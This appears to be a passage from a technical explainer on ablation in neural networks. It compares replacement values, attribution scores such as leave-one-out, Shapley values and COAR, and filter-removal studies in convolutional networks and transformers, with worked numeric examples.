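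Running both ablations separates the two parts, because in the linear case the difference between zero damage and mean damage is exactly w²m². The mean depends on the reference data. In Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, a unit that detects English text has the same value on every English prompt, so v is 0 and mean ablation does no damage, but zeroing the unit could still do a lot. Both results are valid, but an experimenter who zeroes units in one network and mean-ablates them in the other is measuring different things.

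A sparse autoencoder's latent is closer to the variational case, even though it is never negative. If it equals 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99. With w = 1, zeroing it does damage of 1 and mean ablation does damage of 0.99. Zero is also a natural choice because the latent is 0 on almost every token.

If the unit's values on the original and edited inputs have the same mean and variance and a correlation of ρ, the damage from counterfactual ablation is 2w²v(1 − ρ). An unrelated input has ρ = 0 and gives the same damage as resampling. With ρ = 0.9, the damage is 0.2w²v, a fifth of the damage from mean ablation. Low counterfactual damage may therefore mean only that the edit barely changed the unit's value.

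Real networks differ greatly from this calculation. In the linear case, the mean and the optimal constant do equal damage, but in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did only a third as much damage as the mean for the median component. The calculation is more useful for explaining why the methods disagree than for predicting how much they will disagree.

### When the mean does more damage than zero

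In the linear case, replacing a unit with its mean never does more damage than replacing it with zero. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in eleven-layer convolutional networks trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They ablated feature maps cumulatively, once with zeros and once with each map's mean, calculated separately for every position. Zeros did significantly less damage, so they used zeros in all their other experiments.

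The reversal must come from nonlinear layers or from using accuracy as the measure, not just from removing many units at once. If the effects are linear and the measure is squared error, replacing any group of units with their means does no more damage than replacing them with zeros.

Nonlinearity can reverse the order even for a single unit. Suppose a unit equals 10 on the 10% of inputs that contain its pattern and 0 on the rest. The next layer uses two ReLUs to compute min(a, 1), which is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. The unit's mean is 1, so replacing the unit with its mean gives a result of 1 on every input. This is wrong on 90% of inputs, for a mean squared error of 0.9. Replacing the unit with zero is wrong on 10% of inputs, for an error of 0.1. The best constant replacement is 0.1, with an error of 0.09.

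Something similar may have happened in the CIFAR-10 networks. After a ReLU, zero is a common value that usually means the pattern is absent, while the mean of a rarely active filter can be a value the filter almost never produces. Replacing many maps with their means would then add weak evidence for many patterns at once, in a combination no photograph produces. Morcos and colleagues don't explain the result, so this is conjecture.

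In transformers, replacing a unit with zero usually disrupts the output more than replacing it with its mean. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 small for single tasks. Working backwards from the last layer, they ablated one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and removed it permanently if the output changed by less than a threshold. When the task was completing three-letter acronyms, pruning with zeros could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed. Pruning with means produced a model that was 33% smaller, with only two attention heads and all the feed-forward blocks, and got every validation example right. A model 66% smaller still scored 83.6%.

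García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeroing a component is more likely to push later components outside their normal range, because they all read from the same residual path. That is plausible, but the pruning experiments don't test it directly.

Layer normalisation may also be part of the reason why replacing a component's output with zero is harsher in transformers, though this too is a conjecture. Transformers typically rescale the vector on the residual path before each block, so removing one contribution changes the size of all the others. Suppose two components add contributions of length 3 and 4 at right angles. The total has length 5, and dividing by it gives 0.6 and 0.8. Zeroing the second component reduces the total length to 3 and raises the first contribution from 0.6 to 1. A mean replacement that keeps most of the second contribution would cause a smaller change. Batch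 normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, doesn't have this side effect at test time, because it rescales each feature map using fixed statistics from training.

The effect of a replacement also depends on the type of test. In the experiment from *Through the Looking Glass*, zero was the most favourable replacement, but for a reason unrelated to the components under study. Some of the discarded components normally lower the predicted word's score. Zeroing them removes this effect, so the score can end up higher than in the intact model. Li and Janson's measure would count such an increase as damage.

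Training can also change how a network responds to a zeroed unit. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step. Li and Janson point out that a network trained this way learns to treat zero as an absence of information from the unit, which reduces spoofing. But dropout also trains the network to store the same information in several units, so each one matters less. If only one of two architectures was trained with dropout, a difference in the damage caused by zeroing units may reflect the training method.

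### Weights, biases and normalisation

All the methods so far replace a unit's activation. Experimenters can also change its weights, but the two approaches are not always equivalent. They were equivalent in the digit network because it had no biases. If a unit has a bias b and a ReLU, zeroing its incoming weights leaves a constant output of ReLU(b), which may not equal zero or the unit's mean activation.

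*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a complete ablation of a latent dimension, which zeroes both the encoder weights and bias that produce it and the decoder weights that take it as input. The edited model is functionally equivalent to a smaller autoencoder without that dimension.

The choice between zero and the mean matters much less for weights than for activations, because weights tend to average near zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tested this in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model, by replacing 75% or 100% of the weights in selected matrices. Using the whole matrix's average instead of zero changed the KL divergence by about 2% in the median case. Averages over single rows or columns gave a similar ordering by damage but more variation in the model's text. Replacing weights with their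 mean is also an incomplete ablation, because the output still depends on the input. If every weight in a row becomes the row's average, the output is that average times the sum of the inputs.

In convolutional networks, batch normalisation often sits between a filter and its ReLU, so the experimenter has to decide on which side of it to make the replacement. The layer turns a filter's output a into

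γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation recorded in training, and γ and β are learned. Take γ = 1, β = 0 and σ = 1. If the filter's mean output is 3, zeroing it before normalisation produces −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the mean is −3, the same ablation produces +3, a strong signal that the pattern is present at every position of every image. Zeroing the map after the ReLU avoids the problem.

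Some pruning methods use the same formula to shrink γ to zero during training, which leaves only the constant β. Li and Janson note that this resembles optimal ablation, because training sets β to keep the loss low. These methods are meant to make the network smaller, though, and don't measure how important the filter was.

Physically deleting a filter should give the same output as zeroing its final feature map. In *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), deletion removes the filter, its bias and the next layer's weights that apply to its feature map. The next layer sums one term per feature map, and a zeroed map's term is zero, so deleting that term doesn't change the sum. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that in transformers, too, zeroing a component that adds its output to the residual path is equivalent to removing it, while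 mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias.

*Dissecting deep models* (2026) nevertheless reports that removing filters and zeroing them have different effects. It compared the two methods in ResNet-50 and in VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections, on medical images that included brain tumours and breast cancer. It assessed the explanations for fidelity, sparsity, robustness and how easily people could interpret them. Removal sometimes exaggerated or suppressed features and could alter the model's behaviour, while zeroing gave more stable explanations and better preserved the network's structure.

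If zeroing and deletion are equivalent, a difference between their results probably comes from how the experimenters carried them out. A bias or normalisation constant may survive zeroing but not deletion. Residual connections could also explain the difference. The last layer of each block in ResNet-50 adds its feature maps to those on the residual path, so the numbers of maps must match. Deleting a single filter there requires further changes, such as removing the corresponding map from the whole path, which is a larger intervention than zeroing one map. The study is a good reason to check the implementation, but it doesn't show that zeroing is inherently more faithful.

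### How well the methods agree

Different replacements can lead to the same conclusion. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found mean ablation less disruptive than zero ablation, but the first feed-forward block ranked most important under both.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies circuits, small sets of units that seem responsible for a task, in five language models and six tasks. It finds that circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks are not specific to their task, since removing another task's circuit does about as much harm as removing the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons are much more specific. The original experiments replaced the removed units with zeros, and as a check, the researchers repeated them with means over altered versions of the prompts.

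Both findings held. For circuits of heads and blocks, the accuracy losses with zeros and with means had a correlation of 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find the circuit. The specificity of neuron circuits, measured as the extra accuracy lost when the circuit belongs to the task, was higher with means than with zeros. It rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points under the first method and from 26.8 to 30.7 under the second. The two replacements disagreed most in two Llama models under the second method. In these models, the loss from removing a neuron circuit exceeded the loss from removing a random set of the same size by 48% or 49% of the original accuracy with zeros, but by only 36% or 39% with means.

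This agreement is much stronger than the rank correlation of 0.590 that Li and Janson found between zero and counterfactual ablation. The two studies differ in several ways, including the replacements they compare. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than KL divergence. Removing a whole circuit often does so much harm that the choice of replacement may matter less, while small differences between single units are probably more sensitive to that choice.

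A high correlation within transformers also doesn't show that zero ablation is safe for comparing them with other architectures. In the linear case, zero ablation does 1 + m²/v times as much damage as mean ablation. If this factor were 10 for every filter in one network and 1 for every latent in another, the two methods' scores would correlate perfectly within each network. But zero ablation would make the filters look ten times as important, relative to the latents, as mean ablation would.

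## Turning ablation effects into scores

A network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of intact and ablated units, and each can give a different output. To state how much each unit contributes, researchers have to condense these outputs into one number per unit, called its attribution. Different methods can give different attributions for the same network, even with the same units, replacement values and data.

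Here, N is the set of all units, and V(S) is the output measure when the units in S are intact and the rest are ablated. Higher values of V are better.

### One unit at a time

The simplest attribution is the leave-one-out score, which is the damage from ablating unit i alone:

LOOᵢ = V(N) − V(N without i)

This takes one extra run of the network per unit, or 22,720 runs to score every filter in Shah and colleagues' ResNet-50. A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. If the ablation changes the unit's weights by δᵢ, then

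V(N without i) ≈ V(N) + ∇ᵢV · δᵢ

where ∇ᵢV is the slope of the output measure with respect to those weights. Zeroing weights θᵢ means that δᵢ = −θᵢ, so the score is about θᵢ · ∇ᵢV. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every unit. The same two methods, applied to activations instead of weights, are known in language-model research as activation patching and attribution patching.

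The estimate is good only if V changes almost linearly between the intact and the ablated network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) illustrates the problem with a unit y whose effect saturates. Suppose the output is min(y, 1) and y = 2. (The paper prints max, but the example needs min.) The slope at y = 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero, yet setting y to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The estimate can also be too large. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y = 1.1, the slope is 1 and the estimated damage is 1.1, but the true damage is 0.1.

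### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own method, neuron conductance, avoids relying on the slope at a single point. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input x. At each small step, it multiplies the change in the unit by the slope of the output with respect to the unit, and it adds up the results:

Condʸ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

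F is the network's output, and the derivatives are taken at x′ + α(x − x′). In the saturating example, suppose y rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The slope is 1 until y reaches 1, then 0, so the conductance is 1, which matches the true damage. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs reduces to the integral of ∂F/∂y along the unit's own path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) uses this equivalence to compute conductance with less computation.

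Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, use the average slope by itself. Their internal influence for unit j is

χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ) P(x) dx

where zⱼ is the unit's activation, g is the part of the network that comes after it, and P is the distribution of inputs the researcher wants to explain. P can be a single photograph, all photographs of cats, or the path from a baseline.

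Internal influence can have the opposite sign to the unit's contribution. Suppose a unit computes y = −x and the network outputs y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The conductance is −1, but the internal influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this as an error, though +1 correctly describes how the output would change if the unit's value rose. Internal influence also depends on the unit's scale, which is a bigger problem for comparing architectures. Multiplying a unit's value by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change its leave-one-out score or its conductance, but it cuts the internal influence to a tenth.

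Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these scores with single-filter ablations on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the ten top-scoring filters for each. The correlation with the drop in the predicted class's score was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. They had expected this test to favour the gradient, because ablating one filter is much like measuring a slope over a larger step. In another test, they trained small classifiers on only each method's five top-ranked filters. Conductance did best, with an average accuracy of 69%, against 57% for gradient times activation. The best method therefore depends on the test, and single-ablation tests favour scores that resemble leave-one-out.

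### Shapley values

Leave-one-out considers a unit only when every other unit is intact. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also considers what the unit adds when others are missing. Imagine starting with every unit ablated and restoring them one by one in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in V when it returns, taken over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write it as

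φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that excludes unit i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Dividing by this number gives each set size the same total weight.

This formula is appealing because it is the only way to divide V(N) − V(∅) among the units that has these three properties. A unit that never changes V gets zero. Two interchangeable units get equal scores. If V is the sum of two measures, each unit's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

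Computing the value exactly would require testing every combination of units, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders. They skip the part of each order in which so few units are intact that the network barely works, and they concentrate their samples on filters that might be among the most important. For most filters in the image network SqueezeNet, this took fewer than 10,000 samples, while plain sampling took around 100,000.

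Shapley values are better than conductance at identifying the filters whose removal does the most harm. In Inception-v3, a convolutional network, removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. With conductance, this took about twice as many filters. This is good evidence that ranking by Shapley value finds damaging sets of filters, but it doesn't test whether the size of each score is right.

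### Regression over random ablations

COAR, short for component attribution via regression, is Shah and colleagues' method of estimating scores from many ablations at once. For one input, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random set containing a fixed fraction α of the units.
2. Ablate the set by zeroing its weights, run the network on the input and record the output measure.
3. Repeat this m times with new random sets.
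4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded outputs from which units were intact.

The fitted model is

g(k) = b + Σᵢ wᵢkᵢ

where kᵢ is 1 if unit i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient wᵢ is the unit's score, and b is the intercept. The regression chooses the values that minimise the squared difference between g and the recorded outputs. LIME, a well-known method that Covert and colleagues include in their survey, fits a similar additive model to parts of the input instead of parts of the network.

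For classifiers, the output measure is the correct-class margin:

margin = (logit of the correct class) − (highest logit of any other class)

A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting its scores into probabilities. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. For example, if those logits are 6 and 4, the margin is 2. The margin is positive exactly when the network classifies the image correctly.

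A sum of fixed scores can't fully describe a network whose units interact. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the quality of the fit as an empirical question.

### Three networks with two units

All of these methods except internal influence agree when the output is a weighted sum of the units. If the output is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, and both the replacement value and the unit's value on the baseline input are zero, each method gives unit i a score of wᵢaᵢ. The methods can differ when units interact.

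Consider three networks, each with two units that both equal 1. The first network outputs the maximum of the two units, the second their average and the third their minimum. An ablation sets a unit to 0.

| | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both units intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one unit intact | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output with neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
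| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression coefficient of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression intercept | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The maximum network works like Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, so removing one unit does no damage. In the minimum network, both units are necessary, so removing either one does as much damage as removing both. Leave-one-out therefore makes the three networks look very different.

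Each unit has the same Shapley value in the maximum and minimum networks. It is restored first in half of all orders and second in the other half. In the maximum network, it adds 1 when restored first and 0 when restored second, and in the minimum network these values are reversed. Its average contribution is 0.5 in both.

The regression, fitted to all four on/off combinations with equal weight, gives the same coefficients for a similar reason. Each coefficient is the average of the unit's effect with the other unit intact and its effect with the other ablated. The intercepts differ. The maximum network's average output is 0.75, and the two coefficients account for 0.5 of it, leaving an intercept of 0.25. The minimum network's average output is 0.25, so its intercept is −0.25. But researchers usually report and rank the coefficients, which are the same whether or not the network has a spare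 unit.

Both answers are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one unit. Dividing credit for the output among units requires scores that add up to the whole, and equal shares are reasonable when the units are interchangeable. A claim that two architectures depend on their units to the same degree is meaningless without a specified score.

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows how these scores are related. If each unit stays intact independently with probability p, a unit's regression coefficient equals its average effect on the output across the random states of the other units. In the example, the coefficient is 1 − p for the maximum network, 0.5 for the average and p for the minimum. Weighting all four combinations equally in the fit corresponds to p = 0.5. As p approaches 1, the coefficient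 approaches the leave-one-out score, and averaging it over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

COAR ablates only 5% or 10% of units at a time. At 5%, p is 0.95 and the coefficients would be 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, which are much closer to leave-one-out than to the equal scores in the table. This does not hold for larger groups of units. If the output requires 100 particular units to all be intact, each has a leave-one-out score of 1. At p = 0.95, the other 99 are all intact only 0.6% of the time, so the coefficient is about 0.006. Two studies that use different ablation fractions are therefore measuring different quantities.

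### How well COAR predicts new ablations

To test COAR, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of units and compared the resulting margins with the fitted model's predictions. They calculated the correlation for each test image, then averaged over images. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they ablated 10% of the units at a time and fitted the regression on 50,000 ablations. For the two ImageNet networks, they ablated 5% at a time, using 100,000 ablations for the ResNet-50 and 200,000 for the ViT-B/16.

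| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times parameter | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Neuron conductance | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Internal influence | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

COAR was the best method in every network. It had an advantage because its training data came from the same kind of ablation as the test, but it stayed ahead when the test ablated a larger share of units. With 10% of units ablated instead of 5%, its correlation fell to 0.48 in the ResNet-50 and 0.58 in the ViT, while leave-one-out's fell to 0.10 and 0.39. In the ResNet-50, COAR still beat leave-one-out with a fifth of its usual ablations (20,000, slightly fewer than leave-one-out needs), so extra computation doesn't fully explain its lead.

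Shah and colleagues found near-zero correlations for conductance, while Dhamdhere and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 using a different test. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed one filter at a time and looked only at the ten top-scoring filters per photograph, whereas Shah and colleagues removed more than a thousand units at once from each ImageNet network. Conductance also describes what happens as the input changes from a baseline, which is a different intervention from zeroing weights. The low correlations show that conductance poorly predicts the effects of large random ablations, but they don't show that it fails at its original purpose.

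### What equal accuracy does not show

The ResNet-18 and the ViT have almost the same correlation, 0.75 and 0.76. This means that adding up individual scores predicts the effect of random ablations about equally well in both, at the fractions tested. A researcher can therefore put similar trust in the two sets of scores for that purpose. It doesn't follow that a score of 0.1 means the same thing in both networks. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying all of one network's logits by ten would multiply its scores by ten and leave the correlation unchanged. (Putting scores from different models on one scale requires a separate normalisation.)

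Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the units work together in the same way. In the two-unit example with all four combinations, the regression's predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs in both the maximum network, which has a spare unit, and the minimum network, which needs both units. With p = 0.95, the correlation is 0.31 for the maximum network and 0.99 for the minimum. Whether the fit differs between the two networks therefore depends on the ablation fraction.

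Removing 5% of units may also be a milder intervention in one architecture than in another. Shah and colleagues found that ablating 15% of units lowered accuracy significantly in the ResNets but not in the ViT. This may help explain why the gradient estimate did so much better in the ViT, since a straight line approximates the effect of a small disturbance more easily. But architecture isn't the only influence, because a smaller ViT trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.65, the same as the ResNet-50 and well below the ViT-B/16.

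Shah and colleagues also warn that "ablation is not removal". COAR predicts the outputs that result from zeroing, so its scores include spoofing as well as deletion, and predicting those outputs more accurately doesn't separate the two. As a check, they halved the activations of units in the ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them. The resulting scores were very similar and could also predict the effects of zeroing. This suggests that the choice between zeroing and halving matters little in that one convolutional network, but halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, so the test provides little evidence about other replacements.

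### The choice of output measure

Every score in this section depends on V. Even for a single image, common output measures can rank the damage from two ablations differently. Suppose a three-class classifier assigns a logit of 6 to the correct class, 4 to the next most likely class and 0 to the third.

| Effect of the ablation | Change in correctness | Change in log-probability | Change in margin |
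|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit falls from 6 to 5 | none | −0.19 | −1 |
| Third logit rises from 0 to 4 | none | −0.11 | 0 |
| All three logits fall by 3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Correct logit falls from 6 to 3 | right to wrong | −1.20 | −3 |

Accuracy shows whether the network's decisions changed. It is easy to interpret, but it misses any damage that leaves the correct class ranked first. Log-probability measures how much confidence the network lost in the correct class relative to all the alternatives together. The margin measures the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, so it can miss a change in the remaining classes, as in the second row. A score based only on the correct class's logit would drop sharply in the third row, although every probability stays the same.

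The measure also affects whether units appear to interact. Suppose that removing either of two units halves the probability of the correct class, from 1 to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0.25. Each removal alone lowers the probability by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by only 0.75, so the units seem partly redundant. On a natural log scale, each removal alone lowers the score by about 0.69 and removing both lowers it by about 1.39, so the effects add exactly. One architecture could therefore appear more redundant than another only because its effects were measured on a probability scale and the other's on a log scale.

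Different measures can also explain different behaviours. Leino and colleagues looked for the feature maps that most influenced a convolutional network's classification of a photograph as a sports car. To explain why the network recognised a sports car, they used the score for "sports car", and the top two maps responded to the wheel and the side of the car. To explain why it didn't choose "convertible", they used the difference between the scores for the two classes, and the most influential map responded to the hard top, which distinguishes a sports car from a convertible.

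Ghorbani and Zou found a similar effect across a whole network. They scored the filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to two measures. The first was accuracy, and the second was the success of an adversarial attack, which alters images slightly to cause errors, minus accuracy on unaltered images. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.3. The network, the units and the replacement value were the same for both sets, so a similarly low correlation between networks with different architectures might reflect only a change of measure.

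An autoencoder has no correct class, so researchers usually measure its reconstruction error, often the squared difference between the input and the output summed over pixels. This error measures how much of the input's detail is lost, whether or not that detail matters for any task. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, an ablation that shifts every pixel by a barely visible 0.1 adds an error of 7.84. An ablation that erases a bright stroke of five pixels adds an error of only 5, even if that stroke distinguishes a 7 from a 1. A classifier's margin could easily rank the two ablations in the opposite order.

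## Removing convolutional filters

An experimenter ablates a convolutional filter by setting every value in its feature map to a constant, usually zero, and running the test set through the network again without retraining it. They record how much accuracy falls over all images and within each class, then restore the filter and move to the next.

If each of C classes has the same number of test images, the overall damage D is the average of the damage to the classes:

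D = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_C) / C

A filter that matters to only one class looks less important the more classes the network has, because overall accuracy averages across classes. Suppose removing the filter lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the others unchanged. Overall accuracy then falls by 5 points in a network with ten classes, 0.14 with 365 and 0.05 with a thousand. This averaging explains much of a 2018 dispute about whether filters that respond to a single class are important.

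### Selectivity and overall damage

Researchers often describe a filter by whatever activates it most, such as wheels or dog heads. Morcos and colleagues asked whether a network depends most on the units that are easiest to describe in this way. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its mean activity on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activity on all the other classes. A unit with a mean of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The score is 0 if the unit is equally active on every class and 1 if it is active on only one.

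Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss after its ablation. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, and for many highly selective units, ablation raised the loss very little. In the eleven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating selective filters did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

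Their units were neurons in the digit network but whole feature maps in the others, and selectivity describes a neuron better than a feature map. A neuron's selectivity is computed from the same number that the ablation removes. They averaged a feature map's activity over all positions before computing its selectivity, but ablating the map also removes information about where the filter's pattern appeared. An edge filter could be equally active on every class, and so have a selectivity of zero, yet be vital because later layers need to know where the edges are. This may be why most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from early layers.

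Layer width may also have contributed. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 filters in its first layer and 512 in its last, so one filter is 1.6% of the first layer but 0.2% of the last. Ablating filters in early layers did more damage, and selectivity rose with depth. Pooling all the layers could therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. Even allowing for these problems, the results don't support the idea that selective filters matter most to overall performance, because selectivity and damage were also unrelated within the later layers.

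### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) recorded both the overall drop in accuracy and the largest drop in any single class. They tested ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One filter in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowers overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy falls by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall loss of 0.2 points corresponds to a total of 73 points across the 365 classes, so these two classes account for about half of it. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowers accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in this layer, removing the filter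 lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points, although removing any single filter lowers overall accuracy by less than one point.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective filters tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But they found that removing a more selective filter does more harm to the class it affects most. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a filter's removal, using the filter's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of the filters in AlexNets it had not seen, while guessing among 365 classes would rarely be right. Selectivity therefore predicts fairly well which classes will lose accuracy, though it is a poor guide to the overall loss.

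Zhou and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible. This is convincing for networks with hundreds of classes, but less so for CIFAR-10, which has only ten. If removing a filter lowered accuracy on one of those classes by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which is hard to miss. Position and differences in layer width seem more likely to explain the negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

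The largest drop in any class can also be misleading, because the maximum of hundreds of noisy numbers is usually well above zero. Suppose an ablation turns 2% of images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random across classes. On Places, with 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 4 points. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 50 test images per class, it would lose about 10. The losses of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be this kind of noise, but a difference in largest drops between two datasets could easily come from their numbers of classes and images.

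Zhou and colleagues ran a control that helps with this problem. They randomly rotated a layer's axes, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back, which removed a random mixture of filters instead of a single one. Removing a mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single filter did. Chance affects both kinds of ablation, so the difference is good evidence that individual filters specialise.

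How much filters specialise depends on training as well as architecture. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the largest drops in class accuracy in every convolutional layer while leaving overall accuracy about the same. Dropout on the last convolutional layer also reduced these drops in that layer, but increased them in the layer before. If only one of two networks uses batch normalisation, its filters may look less specialised for that reason alone.

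Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, applied the selectivity formula to ablation damage, using the largest change in any class's accuracy and the average change in the others. The bed filter would score about 0.99. This index has no units, which makes it attractive for comparing networks, but chance can also produce a high score. If a harmless ablation happened to lower one class's accuracy by 10 points while the average change in the others was zero, it would score 1.

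In small networks trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing, they also found that the units most active on a class, the units most selective for it and the units whose removal most affected that class formed different clusters. They judged the clusters by eye from two-dimensional maps, so the finding is suggestive, not precise. They concluded that no single measure establishes a unit's importance.

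### Whether networks need selective filters

These ablations don't show whether a network could have learned its task without selective filters. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity.

Penalising selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network tested perform worse.

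This is strong evidence that convolutional networks don't need highly selective filters, but it doesn't contradict the results for single classes. AlexNet can depend on its bed filter even if different training would have produced an equally accurate network without one.

### Removing groups of filters

In 2019, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters from VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet. For each filter in a layer, they removed that filter and the ones with the most similar weights, so that each group made up 10% or 25% of the layer. Unlike removing a random tenth of the filters, this removes a filter for one kind of pattern along with its closest substitutes.

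Removing a fixed share of filters also accounts for differences in layer width. Ten per cent is about 6 filters in each of the first two layers and 51 in each of the last eight. Two layers, which Meyes and colleagues number 33 and 46, were much more sensitive than the rest. These are the eleventh and fifteenth convolutional layers in the standard PyTorch version of the network. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the early layers to matter most because their features are general-purpose.

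How the layers compared depended on the share of filters removed. Removing 25% of the filters did far more damage than removing 10% in layers 7, 17 and 20, but hardly more in layer 40, perhaps because other filters detect the same patterns. Layers 33 and 46 stood out less at 25% than at 10%. A ranking of layers at one fraction may therefore not hold at another, even within a single network.

The effects also varied by class. One class lost much more accuracy than the other example classes when Meyes and colleagues removed 10% of layer 7 or layer 20, but less when they removed 10% of layer 33. Accuracy on some classes improved, especially after ablations in layers that mattered little overall.

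To test how well the network could recover, they then removed a quarter of the filters in layer 33 or 46, froze the earlier layers and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training data, top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest-scoring) was within a point of its original value. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the filters in one of these layers, retraining brought accuracy to less than 4 points from the original. A large drop in accuracy when filters are removed from a trained network therefore doesn't mean that the task requires those filters.

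### Using damage to prune and label filters

Engineers who compress networks also need to know which filters they can remove. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017) defines a filter's importance as the drop in classification accuracy after its removal. The paper's algorithm repeatedly removes the least important filter and recalculates the scores each time, because a filter can become essential once its substitutes are gone.

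In AlexNet's second layer, the algorithm removed 102 of 256 filters, and overall accuracy fell from 57% to 54%. Abbasi-Asl and Yu had sorted the filters by hand into 30 groups that responded to similar patterns, and the algorithm tended to keep at least one from each group. This suggests that many of the removed filters were redundant, although the groups depend on human judgement.

Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second responded mainly to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. A reader would also need to know what share of all the filters respond to colour to judge how strong that evidence is.

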